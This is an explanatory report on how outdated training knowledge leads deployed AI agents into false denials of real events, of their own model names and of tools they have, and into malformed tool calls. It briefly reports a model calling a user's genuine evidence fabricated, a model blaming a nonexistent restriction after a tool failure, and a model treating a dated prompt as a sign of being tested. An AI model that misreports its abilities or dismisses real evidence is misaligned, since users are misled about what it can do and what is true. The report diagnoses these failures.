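# Out-of-date training knowledge in deployed AI agents: false denials, tool errors and how agents check live sources

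## Why does a deployed model's knowledge fall behind?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its developer trains it on an enormous collection of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. What the model retains about the world is stored in those weights and is called its parametric knowledge, or memory for short. It stops growing when training stops. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing.

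Companies then keep the model in service for a year or more while the world changes. A chatbot with outdated knowledge gives outdated answers, but an agent also acts on that knowledge. An agent is a model that works in steps, calling tools such as a web search or a code runner and reading the results. It may turn down a task because it doesn't recognize the product involved, or write code that calls functions that no longer exist.

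### From cutoff to retirement

Developers first gather and clean the training data, then run pre-training, the long phase in which the model learns from the bulk of the text. Shorter rounds of post-training turn this predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions. Testing follows and often leads to more post-training. In *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, a June 2026 talk on Conffab, Mark McDonald of Google DeepMind put the time between freezing the dataset and releasing the model at six to twelve months. Developers often reuse a dataset for the next generation of models, which lengthens the gap. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), compiled mostly from the makers' documentation, gives about four months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and about sixteen for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, both outside McDonald's range.

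According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a reference page for developers, the model's training data ends in June 2026. Anthropic released the model on September 1, 2026, and undertakes not to retire it before September 1, 2027. Its knowledge was therefore at least two months old at release and will be at least fourteen months old when it is retired. A newer model does not necessarily have more recent knowledge. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives the same June 2026 cutoff for the successor, Claude Fable 5.2, and its *Model deprecations* page rules out retirement before November 9, 2027. The gap is longer for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model with reliable knowledge up to February 2025. Anthropic still listed it as active in December 2026, twenty-two months later.

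Developers seldom keep training a released model on recent text, and mostly wait for the next release instead. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a paper on measuring cutoffs, explains that continued training is impractical for large models and risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training damages abilities the model already had.

### What changes in the meantime

An API (application programming interface) is a set of functions or requests that one program offers to others. The makers of an API usually deprecate part of it before removing it, which means they mark it for removal or replacement while it still works. Anthropic uses the same terms for its models. A deprecated model still answers requests but has a retirement date, and requests to a retired model fail. A program that was correct when a model's training data ended can therefore start to produce warnings and then break while the model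 is still in use.

In *please mind the model gap*, Paul Kinlan, who leads developer relations for Google's Chrome browser, measured how many Chrome releases models were behind. A model with a January 2025 cutoff had missed more than fifteen stable releases at the time of writing. Other models were five, seventeen or twenty-two behind. Kinlan's later summary, *Where my head is at with LLMs and the web*, put even the freshest model several versions behind and most models ten to twenty behind. These counts go out of date quickly. For example, Google scheduled Chrome 152 for September 1, 2026 and Chrome 154 for September 23.

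A release count is a crude measure, since most of a browser stays the same from one version to the next. Whether a change adds something or replaces something matters more. McDonald makes this point about software libraries. When a library gets a new major version, a model can often keep writing for the previous one, and the code is a little old-fashioned but works. When the makers drop a library and publish a different one, code written from the model's memory fails.

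Google launched a Python library for its own models in 2023, but because of the training lag, the models began to use it competently only around Gemini 1.5 and 2.0. By then Google was ready to deprecate it in favor of a new one. McDonald expected models to be able to use the new library from about early 2026, but Google had already launched another API at the end of 2025. With a lag this long, models that write code for a platform can stay permanently out of date if the platform keeps changing its APIs.

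### Why the cutoff date is blurred

A model can know less about the last few months before its training data cutoff than about earlier periods. Anthropic publishes both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The two dates coincide for Claude Fable 5.1. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the training data cutoff is August 2025, but the reliable knowledge cutoff is May 2025. Such a gap probably arises because people keep writing about an event or a product for years, so when data collection ends, most of what they will eventually write about the last few months does not yet exist.

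Old text also crowds out new text. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Dated Data*, where they introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a resource that a model matches best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and computed each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff.

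As expected, models trained only on the Pile, an open text collection with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, matched Wikipedia as of that month. The RedPajama model matched the articles as they stood in 2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Falcon RW's makers had excluded wikipedia.org entirely, but the model still matched Wikipedia from around January 2020 because other websites had copies of its articles.

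Cheng and colleagues traced the mismatches to two causes. New crawls of the web bring in a lot of old text. Deduplication, the step in which developers delete repeated passages, also misses copies that differ slightly, so many near-identical old versions can remain beside one new version. They give the example of a person who asks for tax advice from a model whose advertised cutoff is 2023 but whose effective cutoff for the tax code is 2022.

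New versions of software libraries are underrepresented in training text for the same reason. Suppose a library had one interface for four years and changed it six months before the cutoff. The training text then contains four years of tutorials, forum answers and published code for the old interface, but only six months of material for the new one. As a result, a model can still write code for the old interface even if it has seen the new one.

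The models in *Dated Data* are now old, but newer models show the same unevenness. In its model card for *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that users may find the model's knowledge of some domains limited to January 2025, fourteen months earlier. PELCRA's *LLMLagBench* project, which tests models on more than 1,700 questions about news events with known dates, often finds several partial cutoffs in a single model and attributes them to the different phases of training.

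Post-training can also update a model's knowledge of one subject without updating the rest. McDonald reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash handled Google's new library far better than earlier models did, and credited a more recent cutoff and, in part, deliberate post-training on the library. The more recent cutoff is doubtful, since *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* found that Google's documentation lists a January 2025 cutoff for Gemini 3.5 Flash and the rest of its generation.

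Some material never enters the training data. In Kinlan's *The web the model sees*, models showed no recall of ChromeStatus.com, the site that tracks Chrome's features. This is probably because the site loads its text with JavaScript, which many crawlers do not run.

### Why a model does not notice time passing

A model's weights don't change between release and retirement, so they don't record how much time has passed. Unless the context (the text available to the model while it works) contains a date, the model can infer the date only from its training data, which makes the present look like the period just before the cutoff.

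van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested this in two ways. One test was grammatical. They gave a model an opening such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of a past verb next ("was") with that of a present or future one ("is", "will"). The first year in which present and future forms win marks the year that the model implicitly treats as now. Across 13 models that had been through pre-training only, this year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. The other test asked for the current year outright. Here post-training made the difference. Two models from the Allen Institute for AI gave inconsistent years before it and always gave 2023, their cutoff year, after it.

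A deployer can put the date in the system prompt, the text placed before the conversation. In tests on fairly small open models, over 351 target years, this changed the year that the models stated in 94.6 percent of cases but the year implied by their verbs in only 1.7 percent. The result may not apply to a large deployed agent, partly because choosing a verb differs greatly from judging whether a library has changed. Still, a model that can state today's date may not have adjusted everything else to match.

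To adjust for how much it has missed, a model also needs its own cutoff date, which models often report wrongly. According to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates*, the maintainers of Alibaba's Qwen models have called such self-reports unreliable because the models are not trained to identify themselves.

### Where an agent's beliefs come from

"Belief" here means whatever a model treats as true when it writes or acts. An agent's beliefs come from either its weights or its context, and several parties contribute to the context.

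The deployer writes the system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company uses system prompts in its own apps to supply up-to-date information, such as its current models and products, and that these updates do not apply to the API. The same model can therefore have current information about Anthropic's products in Anthropic's apps but outdated information in an outside developer's program.

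Most of the rest of the model's context comes from the harness, the software that gives the model tools, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The harness adds definitions that give each tool's name, description and accepted arguments. After each call, it adds the result, such as a page of documentation, an error message or a list of installed packages. The user can also add information by pasting in a document or just saying that something exists.

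These sources age at different rates. The weights date from training, while a system prompt or tool definition is as current as its last edit. A tool result can describe the world at the moment of the call, but a search may well return a page from three years ago. A user may be right, mistaken or out of date. Kinlan observes that when a coding tool switches between models for cost or speed, the version of the web that its code assumes also changes without notice.

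### Telling stale knowledge from its look-alikes

Stale knowledge is knowledge a model learned in training that was true at its cutoff but no longer is. For example, in June 2026 a developer could still set temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, when calling Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic then removed the setting for every model in the API version of October 21, 2026, which returns an error for any request that includes it. A model with a June 2026 cutoff would be relying on stale knowledge if it recommended setting temperature in the new version.

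Three other things look much like outdated knowledge to a user. The first is hallucination, which Anthropic (2026) describes in its Transparency Hub as stating false information as if it were true. An example is inventing a function that never existed in any version of a library. The second is missing information about the deployment, such as which tools the harness offers or which model is answering. Newer training data could not settle that for a particular installation. The third is a correct report of a real restriction. Anthropic notes that an administrator can disable web search for an organization even where the model supports it, and an agent that reports being unable to search there is right.

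Three questions separate the cases.

| What the user is seeing | Was the claim true at the cutoff? | Did a later change make it false? | What does current information do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale knowledge | Yes | Yes | Corrects it |
| Invention | No | No | Corrects it, and older documentation does too |
| Missing deployment information | Depends on the installation | No | Corrects it only if it describes this installation |
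| Correct report of a restriction | Irrelevant: it is true now | No | Confirms it |

The last column is the easiest to check and the least informative, because a function will be missing from current documentation whether it was invented or withdrawn. Only a dated record of the change can distinguish the two. In a case without such a record, from a Chrome mailing list, a developer found in December 2025 that a function for Chrome's built-in AI had disappeared. Baheux (2026), in *How to get context window size & other model properties*, replied that the API had changed and that various AI models did not yet reflect the change. The function had once existed, so a model that still recommends it has not invented it. Whether the model's knowledge is stale in the strict sense depends on when the function was removed and on the model's cutoff.

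Blurred cutoffs complicate the first question. If a library changed two months before a model's published cutoff, the old form was already wrong on that date, but the error may still come from old text. In such cases, the effective cutoff for the subject is a better guide, if anyone has measured it. Even a claim that passes all three questions is only consistent with old knowledge, because a model can also guess an outdated answer. Comparing models whose data ends before the change with models whose data ends well after it gives stronger evidence, particularly if the models are otherwise similar.

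## What do models deny that in fact exists?

A false denial is a model's statement that something real does not exist or that something possible cannot be done. It is the easiest effect of old knowledge to spot, because the user often has the thing on the screen. The best-known cases concern the current year, a model's own name and the US presidency. Their causes differ, and in the presidency case the event happened before the model's knowledge cutoff.

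### A model that rejected the date

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 on November 17, 2025, the day before Google released it. The model insisted that the year was 2024. Its pre-training data ended in 2024, according to a TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana republished. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results from 2025, the model replied that he was trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes, and it described "dead giveaways" in the images that supposedly proved this.

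Karpathy then realized he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched and wrote, "My internal clock was wrong," confirming the headlines he had shown it, including one about a delay to the video game Grand Theft Auto VI.

The model's first mistake was to assume that the year was 2024. Each later step followed reasonably from the one before: an article dated November 2025 had to be fake, so its images should contain signs of fabrication. More evidence of the same kind doesn't help, because under that assumption a more convincing article is a better forgery. The "giveaways" had no value as evidence, because the model found them in genuine images.

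Turning on search gave the model new information, and this came from its own searches instead of from a user it had already treated as untrustworthy. The change of source probably mattered more, since Karpathy had already shown the model search results without effect. But this was one conversation, and nobody tested the two changes separately. Karpathy also thought he had been given an earlier version of the model with an outdated system prompt, in which case the context itself may have supported the wrong date. The incident shows that a very capable model can persist with a wrong date despite good evidence, but not how often the released version did so.

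### A model that denied its own name

Cursor is a code editor that offers models from several companies. In mid-2025, some users who had selected Claude Sonnet 4, then new, asked it which model it was. One of them posted a conversation to Cursor's forum (*Model Discrepancy*) in which the model quoted its system prompt, which described it as "powered by Claude Sonnet 4", but then wrote that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that "there is no Claude Sonnet 4 as far as I know."

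Other users got different answers to much the same question. In *Ask Claude-4-Sonnet which version it is and it replies 3.5!*, the model first agreed with the user that it was Claude 4 Sonnet, then retracted this as a mistake. In *Strange name of the model Claude Sonnet 4*, the model merged the two names, telling Alexander_Radchenko that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet running as the "Claude Sonnet 4" version. This variety suggests that the model had no fixed answer about its name and generated a plausible one each time.

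Some users suspected that Cursor was charging them for the new model and serving the old one. When Hitoshi_Yano raised this in *Could it be Claude 3.5 instead of Claude 4?*, a Cursor representative replied that the team had checked several times and requests were going to the right model. Cursor had an interest in saying so, but anyone could ask the model to identify itself without going through Cursor. On June 24, 2025, deanrie (2025) reported doing this in Anthropic's own console and posted the replies in *Claude 4 Sonnet UI Mislabeling or Misrouting to Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The representative who answered Hitoshi_Yano also pointed to tests in the console and informally estimated, without a count of trials, that about 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

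A new model has little information about its own name. Its weights contain no label that it can read, so when a user asks for its name, it predicts a likely answer, as it would for any other question. Most of its training text dates from before its release, when hardly anyone outside the company had written about it. That text contains a great deal about its predecessors, probably including many conversations in which an earlier model gives its name. An older model's name is therefore the most likely continuation of a sentence that begins "I am Claude".

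A developer can correct this in post-training by teaching the model its exact name. According to the Cursor representative, Anthropic trained its models with only the name "Claude", and the training data included information about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The representative added that a model trained to be helpful may give the most probable answer when it doesn't know.

The same thing happened one generation later, when a Claude Opus model in Google's Antigravity editor called itself "Claude Sonnet 4", as ihssmaheel reported in *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*. A reply there explained that models often guess their identity from training data unless the system instruction states the version. Claude Sonnet 4 had denied that name, but by then it was probably common enough in training text for a later model to claim it by mistake.

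The reply in *Model Discrepancy* contained two errors. The first, "There is no Claude Sonnet 4", came from out-of-date knowledge, since no public model had that name when the training data ended. The second, "I'm Claude 3.5 Sonnet", was never true of this model. More recent training text about other subjects would not have corrected it, because the model lacked information about its own deployment.

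In its own apps, Anthropic supplies that information in the system prompt. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the model its name, family and the names of the other current models. It also states that a user can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier messages from a model with another name may be accurate. A name in the prompt is not always enough, because in the Cursor case the prompt contained the right name and the model contradicted it. Anthropic's fuller description may work better, but Anthropic has published no comparison.

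### A president in the system prompt

Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, published on February 5, 2026, included the sentence "Donald Trump is the current president of the United States" and gave the inauguration date, January 20, 2025. The prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, published twelve days later, and Claude Opus 4.7, published in April, do not include the sentence. Neither does the November 9 version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026). Anthropic gives no reason for including or omitting the sentence.

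The usual explanation comes from software developer Simon Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026). He wrote that without the sentence, the model would deny that Trump was president. He attributed this to the model's cutoff date combined with its knowledge that Trump had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election. He thought Anthropic could drop the sentence for Opus 4.7 because that model's reliable knowledge extended to January 2026.

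The dates fit this account only loosely. Opus 4.6 had reliable knowledge to the end of May 2025, four months after the inauguration, so its training data should have covered who was president. Thin coverage of the last months before a cutoff may be part of the reason for the error. Willison also points to the articles that had built up on the web by 2025, which for years had named Joe Biden as president and rejected claims that Trump had won in 2020. A user's remark that Trump is president resembles those rejected claims. If Willison is right, the model was worse off than if it had no record at all, because the record it had seemed to show that the remark was false.

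The same prompt had a general rule against agreeing with or denying claims about anything after May 2025. The inauguration came before that date, so the rule did not cover it, which may be why Anthropic wrote a separate sentence about it. But Sonnet 4.6, whose reliable knowledge ran only to the beginning of August 2025, had no such sentence in its prompt. Either two more months of text made the sentence unnecessary, or the two models differed in some other way.

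Willison bases his account on an informed reading of the prompts and does not quote a conversation in which Opus 4.6 made the denial. The published prompts are also incomplete. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) got Claude Fable 5.1 to describe rules for ending a conversation that are not in its published prompt. According to the model's output, they come from blocks of instructions that Anthropic adds for particular features. A sentence missing from a published prompt could therefore reach the model some other way, though nothing suggests that this one does.

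### Do current models still do this?

Gemini 3 doubted the date even when it could search. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes a user asking Gemini 3 Pro about current events in February 2026 with search on. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its visible reasoning treated the 2026 dates in the search results as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". Asked about the leading language models, it called GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 fictional projections in its reasoning, though both existed. It also treated the date in its prompt as a hint that it was being tested. The user found that its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so anyone who read only those would have missed the denials. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports a similar case, in which the model edited a newsletter about recent events as if it were fiction.

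Google has released newer Gemini models since then. For the second half of 2026, the best evidence about current models is indirect and comes from the precautions in Anthropic's prompts. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains a notice about two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released them on June 9, 2026, suspended access on June 12 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. Opus 5's reliable knowledge stops at the end of May, so the notice is its only source on these events. Anthropic instructs the model to confirm them if a user asks, and adds that it "doesn't deny the suspension happened".

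The notice was in the prompt by August 9, when Willison (2026) quoted it and said it was meant to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls. It was still there on November 9. Anthropic evidently thought a denial likely enough to warn against it specifically. However, the notice is weaker evidence of false denials than a transcript would be, and it doesn't show how often the model would have made the error without it.

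The same prompt guards against denials of new features in Anthropic's products. When a user selects Fable 5 and asks about certain sensitive topics, a safeguard may send the question to Opus 5 instead. Opus 5 could not have learned about this from its training data, so if the user asks why another model is answering, it might well reply that no such thing happens. Anthropic therefore describes the arrangement in the prompt and includes a passage from its announcement for the model to quote.

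Anthropic also lists its current apps in the prompt, and has to keep extending the list. Claude in PowerPoint was added between the Opus 4.6 prompt of February 2026 and the Opus 4.7 prompt of April. By November the list also included Claude Design, a canvas for making visual work, and Claude Tag, which brings the model into the workplace chat program Slack. After the list, Anthropic tells the model that its product knowledge ends there and that it should send users to Anthropic's website for anything else. If the model follows this instruction, it will refer users who ask about a feature launched after the prompt was written to the website, instead of denying that the feature exists.

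Current models probably still make false denials when nobody gives them up-to-date information. Each has a training cutoff, and Anthropic was still writing instructions against the error in November 2026. A model used outside its maker's own apps may have no such instructions.

### From "I have no record" to "it does not exist"

A model may have no record of something because it does not exist, because it is too new or too obscure for the training data, or because training left no usable trace of it. To conclude that the thing does not exist, the model must also assume that it would have a record if the thing existed. Whether that assumption holds depends on the subject.

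Probability theory makes this precise. Let c, for coverage, be the probability that the model would have a record of the thing if it existed. Assume for simplicity that it never has a record of something that doesn't exist. Finding no record then changes the odds as follows:

odds of non-existence afterwards = odds of non-existence beforehand × 1 / (1 − c)

Suppose nine in ten of the things users ask about by name exist. The odds that a given one doesn't exist are then 1 to 9, a probability of 10 percent. This figure and the values of c below are made up for illustration.

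| Subject | Coverage (c) | Chance of non-existence after finding no record |
|---|---|---|
| Old and well documented | 0.99 | 92 percent |
| From the last months before the cutoff | 0.3 | 14 percent |
| From after the cutoff | 0 | 10 percent |

When a claim concerns something after a model's training cutoff, the model's lack of a record is no evidence either way. It would have no record of a product launched last week whether or not the launch happened. The same is true of news events, such as the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, which some chatbots denied. That leaves only the prior likelihood that the user is right, which is usually high because people seldom ask about a product by its exact name and version number unless it exists.

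For an old, well-documented subject, absence from a model's memory is strong evidence that something did not exist. A model with no record of a French presidential election in 1971 can safely deny that there was one, because an election would have left thousands of traces and nothing can now change what happened that year. A popular software library may be just as old and well documented, but its makers can still add to it. If a model has no record of a function in that library, it has good evidence that the function did not exist at the training cutoff, but much weaker evidence that it does not exist today. For an obscure library, even the function's absence at the cutoff is doubtful.

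A model can also be wrong about whether it has a record, because it has no index of its memory to search. In *How can I know what model I'm actually using?*, a user of Google's Antigravity editor, unsure which model was answering, described one that gave its cutoff as April 2024. The model said it did not know the result of the 2024 US election because the election came after its cutoff, but in the same response it gave the exact electoral vote count, 312 to 226. When a model says it has no record of something, it may be guessing, perhaps from a wrong idea of its own cutoff.

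Models also make the opposite error of describing things that do not exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests for this by asking models for the meaning, date or location of invented things. A model passes if it abstains, which includes expressing uncertainty, asking for more context or pointing out a problem with the question. The reply "there is no such thing" would probably pass too, but it would be a false denial if the question were about a product launched last week.

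An invented name and a real name missing from the training data can look alike to a model, since it has no record of either. Training the model to reject unfamiliar names may therefore reduce fabrications but increase false denials. A test that uses only invented names would detect the drop in fabrications but not the rise in false denials. A reply that admits uncertainty is correct for both kinds of name.

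When a model can check a complete and current list, an item's absence from that list is good evidence that the item doesn't exist. Anthropic applied this idea to tools in its April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7. The model may say that it lacks access to something only after searching the available tools and finding no match.

### Three replies to one question

Suppose that in July 2026 a user asks whether Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in June. The model's knowledge ends in May, and its prompt contains no notice. It could reply in three ways.

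| Reply | If the suspension happened, as it did | If the user were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Denial: "No, there is no model called Claude Fable 5." | False | Still false about the model, even if no suspension took place |
| Dated answer: "I know of no such model as of May 2026, but there may be later news." | True, but leaves the question open | True, but leaves the question open |
| Offer to check: "I can't tell from memory. Shall I search for it?" | A search can confirm it | A search can find the model and no sign of a suspension |

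The denial is wrong in both columns because the model rejected the whole question over an unfamiliar name. The dated answer is true whatever happened in June because it is a claim about the model's knowledge up to a certain date. The user also learns from it what kind of error to look out for. But the model needs the right date, and models often get their own cutoffs wrong, so Anthropic puts the cutoff date in the prompt. Fable 5.1's prompt, for example, gives June 2026 as the end of its reliable knowledge.

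An offer to check is the only one of the three that can lead to an answer, and only if the model has a search tool. A model with one can usually search without asking first. In the April prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic told the model to prefer using its tools over asking the person to look something up. This matters more for an agent in the middle of a long task, which may otherwise stop and wait for permission to run a search that takes seconds.

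In its recent prompts, Anthropic tells the model to answer questions about who holds an office with its latest information, note that this may be outdated and point the user to web search. The model should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after its cutoff that it cannot verify. Anthropic also tells it to mention its cutoff only when relevant, which is sensible because users would soon learn to ignore a warning on every answer. For example, a model asked about a French presidential election in 1971 should say that there wasn't one, without mentioning its cutoff.

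## Why can a model be wrong about its own tools?

A model can have the exact definition of a tool in its context and still deny having the tool, or call it in a form that the harness rejects. It can also describe using a tool that never ran. Out-of-date training knowledge explains only part of this, and following a single tool call from beginning to end helps show which part.

### How a tool call works

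Suppose a developer gives a model a weather tool. The harness adds a definition of the tool to the model's context as text, along with the system prompt and the conversation. The definition contains a name such as get_weather, a short description and a schema that lists the accepted arguments. Here the only argument is a text string called location.

When a user asks whether to take an umbrella in Lisbon, the model continues this text with a special marker followed by the tool's name and the value "Lisbon", as it learned to do in training. Software reading the output detects the marker and extracts the call. The harness checks the call against the schema, runs the tool and adds the forecast to the context as text. The model then answers the user. Armin Ronacher, a programmer who works on the coding harness Pi, calls this process "rather crude in-band signalling" in *Better Models* (2026),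 because commands and ordinary prose share one channel.

Developers can deal with faulty calls in two ways. One is to check each call after the model writes it. *ToolRLA* (2026) describes a system that compares each tool name with a register of real tools. If the name is unknown, the system returns an error message listing the valid names, and the model can try again. The other way is constrained decoding, in which the software that picks each fragment of output rules out any that would break the schema, so the model cannot write an argument name that the schema lacks. Anthropic's "strict" mode appears to work like this.

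A model's only information about its tools comes from its context, because its weights contain no list of them. If a tool's definition is missing from the context, the model has no evidence that the tool exists. If the harness skips a call without adding an error message, nothing in the context shows that the call failed.

But habits from training compete with the context. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured these habits in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* by taking the tool list away. They gave six open models 300 requests, sampled ten tool calls for each request, and recorded how often the most common tool name came up. Its average share ranged from 61 to 78 percent across the models. Given a tool's name without its schema, the models also tended to repeat the same argument names. Some of this consistency may only mean that a request suggests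 an obvious name. Still, models evidently start a task with expectations about their tools, which do no harm as long as the real tools match them.

### Denying a tool that is listed

Sometimes a model says it cannot do something that one of its listed tools does. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) describes a few such cases from a test of how models report failures. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash about fictional internal systems, such as a bank's account records, and gave it one tool for each system. The harness forced the model to call the tool, which then returned something unusable. A few replies blamed a restriction that did not exist instead of honestly reporting the failure. The paper's example is "I am not able to access account balances", although the model had a tool for account balances.

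Of 688 questions that the tools clearly covered, about 12 got such a reply under a plain prompt, and only one did when the prompt told the model to base its answer on the tool's value. The count includes invented policies and permissions, so false claims about the model's abilities may have been rarer. However, the model had to call a tool first, so the test could not detect false denials made before trying one.

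Outdated facts cannot explain these replies, since no training text described the fictional systems. A habit learned in training is a more likely cause. For years chatbots had no access to anyone's accounts or files, and the training text of later models probably contains many replies that say so. Those replies would be outdated knowledge only in a loose sense, because they were true of most earlier chatbots but were never true of this one.

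Other text in the context can also contradict the tool list. *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff* is an unofficial, annotated copy of Anthropic's prompt from April 2026. According to this copy, Claude has two tools for searching past conversations and should ignore any text elsewhere in the context that says it lacks them. If the copy is accurate, Anthropic expected such contradictions.

### Denying a tool that is not loaded yet

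Tool definitions take up room in the context, and an agent connected to a user's email, calendar and company software may have many of them. With tool search, the harness saves room by holding back most definitions and giving the model an extra tool for finding them. The model describes what it needs, the harness adds the matching definitions to the context, and the model can then call those tools normally.

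With tool search, the list of tools in the context is no longer complete, so a tool's absence from it shows only that the tool isn't loaded. A model that overlooks this may tell a user that it can't see their calendar when one search would have found the calendar tool.

Anthropic tried to prevent this in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7. In the unofficial copy, a section labelled "tool_discovery" begins with "The visible tool list is partial by design." The model may be able to search for further tools that provide the user's location, preferences, past conversations, live data or connections to other apps. It should search before it asks the user for such information or says it is unavailable. It doesn't need permission to search and should treat searching as having almost no downside. For the question "did my team win last night", the section calls for two searches, one for a tool that can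 identify the user's team and one for a tool that can fetch the score.

The passage Willison quoted from Anthropic's published prompt states the same rule about searching first in different words. Willison also asked Claude for a list of its tools and got 23 names, including tool_search. Such a list can contain only what is in the context at that moment, so it may leave out tools that are not loaded.

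Old knowledge is not to blame for this error. The model lacks information about its deployment, and only the harness can supply it.

### Tool lists that change during a session

Tools can be added, removed or given different arguments while an agent is working. Updating the tool list used to be awkward because providers cache the processed beginning of a prompt to avoid reprocessing it at every step, and editing the tool definitions there makes the cache useless. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a trial feature, dated September 2026, that avoids this problem. A developer can put a complete tool definition into a system message in the middle of the conversation to add a tool or change an existing tool's schema.

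When a model says a new tool doesn't exist, the fault may lie with the client, the program that collects tool definitions and sends them to the model. Suppose a company's server gains a refund tool at noon, but the client read the server's tool list at nine and never reads it again. The refund tool never enters the model's context, so when a user asks for a refund, the model replies that no such tool is available. The reply is consistent with the list the model received, but that list is out of date.

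The request that the client sent to the model can show which of them is at fault. The client is at fault if the request lacks the new tool definition, and the model is at fault if it denies having the tool even though the definition is there. If a tool's schema changes mid-conversation, the context may also contain both the old and new definitions. A model that follows the old one has an outdated belief that came from the context, not from training.

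### Calling a tool in a remembered form

In a July 2026 post, which Willison (2026) shared on July 4, Ronacher investigated a bug report about Pi's edit tool. The tool takes a file path and a list called "edits", so one call can make several changes. Each entry has two fields, oldText for the passage to replace and newText for the replacement. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, then among Anthropic's newer models, sometimes added fields that are not in the schema. Pi rejected these calls and asked the model to try again.

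Ronacher lists sixteen invented fields, including requireUnique, matchCase, notes, cost and oldText2. In the faulty calls he inspected, the two real fields were correct to the last byte. The model had generated the right edit but made the call invalid by adding invented fields at the end.

The error was hard to reproduce. A fresh request to edit a file never triggered it. It appeared only in longer sessions, after the model had read files and diagnosed a problem. Most of the evidence came from one user, Petr Baudis, who shared his session records. When Ronacher continued Baudis's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20 percent of the time. Removing the thinking blocks, the stored text of the model's earlier reasoning, halved the failure rate. Strict mode eliminated the failures. Older Claude models did not make the error, and neither did the OpenAI Codex models he tried.

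The 20 percent figure comes from one session, which Ronacher used because it showed the problem, so it doesn't show how often the error occurs in general. The result with strict mode is also weak evidence about the cause, because software that cannot output unlisted fields will eliminate them whatever produced them.

Ronacher's hypothesis is that the cause lies in training. He suspects that Anthropic now does part of its post-training in Claude Code, its own coding harness, or in something very similar. Claude Code's edit tool takes a flat list of fields: a file path, an old string, a new string and an optional setting called replace_all. Its client silently drops unknown fields and accepts several alternative names for the real ones. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior led to success on a task. If the harness repairs a malformed call, the task can still succeed, so training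 does not discourage the error.

A model used to Claude Code may have learned that an edit can end with one optional setting. That would explain why the invented fields appear right after a long replacement text, where the model must either close the entry or start another field. Pi's form has no such setting, so the model would make up a plausible name each time, and the names would vary widely, as they do.

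Only Anthropic could test the hypothesis directly, because it does not disclose its training setups. One developer whose harness builds on Pi replied that Claude Fable fails the same way on roughly one edit in five or six, but that is an impression without a published count. Anthropic's newer models may behave differently.

Qi and colleagues provide the best later evidence on the general mechanism. They took about 1,000 requests from two collections of tool-use tests and changed the correct tool's definition, always leaving a valid solution. In one version, they replaced the tool with an equivalent one whose name shared no meaningful word with the original. The table shows how often four recent models then chose a wrong or nonexistent tool.

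| Model | Original tool name | New tool name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9 percent | 19.6 percent |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9 percent | 26.7 percent |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6 percent | 25.6 percent |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6 percent | 31.4 percent |

All four models answered without reasoning first, so the rates may be lower in normal use. The new names might also have caused errors by making tools harder to recognize. To separate this effect from habit, Qi and colleagues returned to their six open models and sorted the requests by how strongly each model favored one tool when it had no list of tools. With a renamed tool, Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly on 18 percent of the requests where its habit was weakest and on 79 percent where it was strongest. When the tool matched the habit, errors stayed low however strong the habit was. If the new names had only made tools harder to recognize, the strength of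 the habit should have mattered much less.

The same paper comes close to testing Ronacher's idea that practice with one form of a tool can make a model worse at another. It applied five published methods for reducing tool errors to two small models (8 and 9 billion parameters), calibrating each method on the original tools. Every method reduced wrong choices on those tools but increased them on the renamed ones. Gorilla, for example, cut Llama's rate of wrong choices from 22.7 to 13.2 percent on the original tools but raised it from 50.4 to 58.9 percent on the renamed ones. The more a method strengthened the model's habits, the more its average error rate rose. These small models chose the wrong tools, whereas Opus 4.8 chose the right tool and added fields, so the experiment makes Ronacher's idea more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

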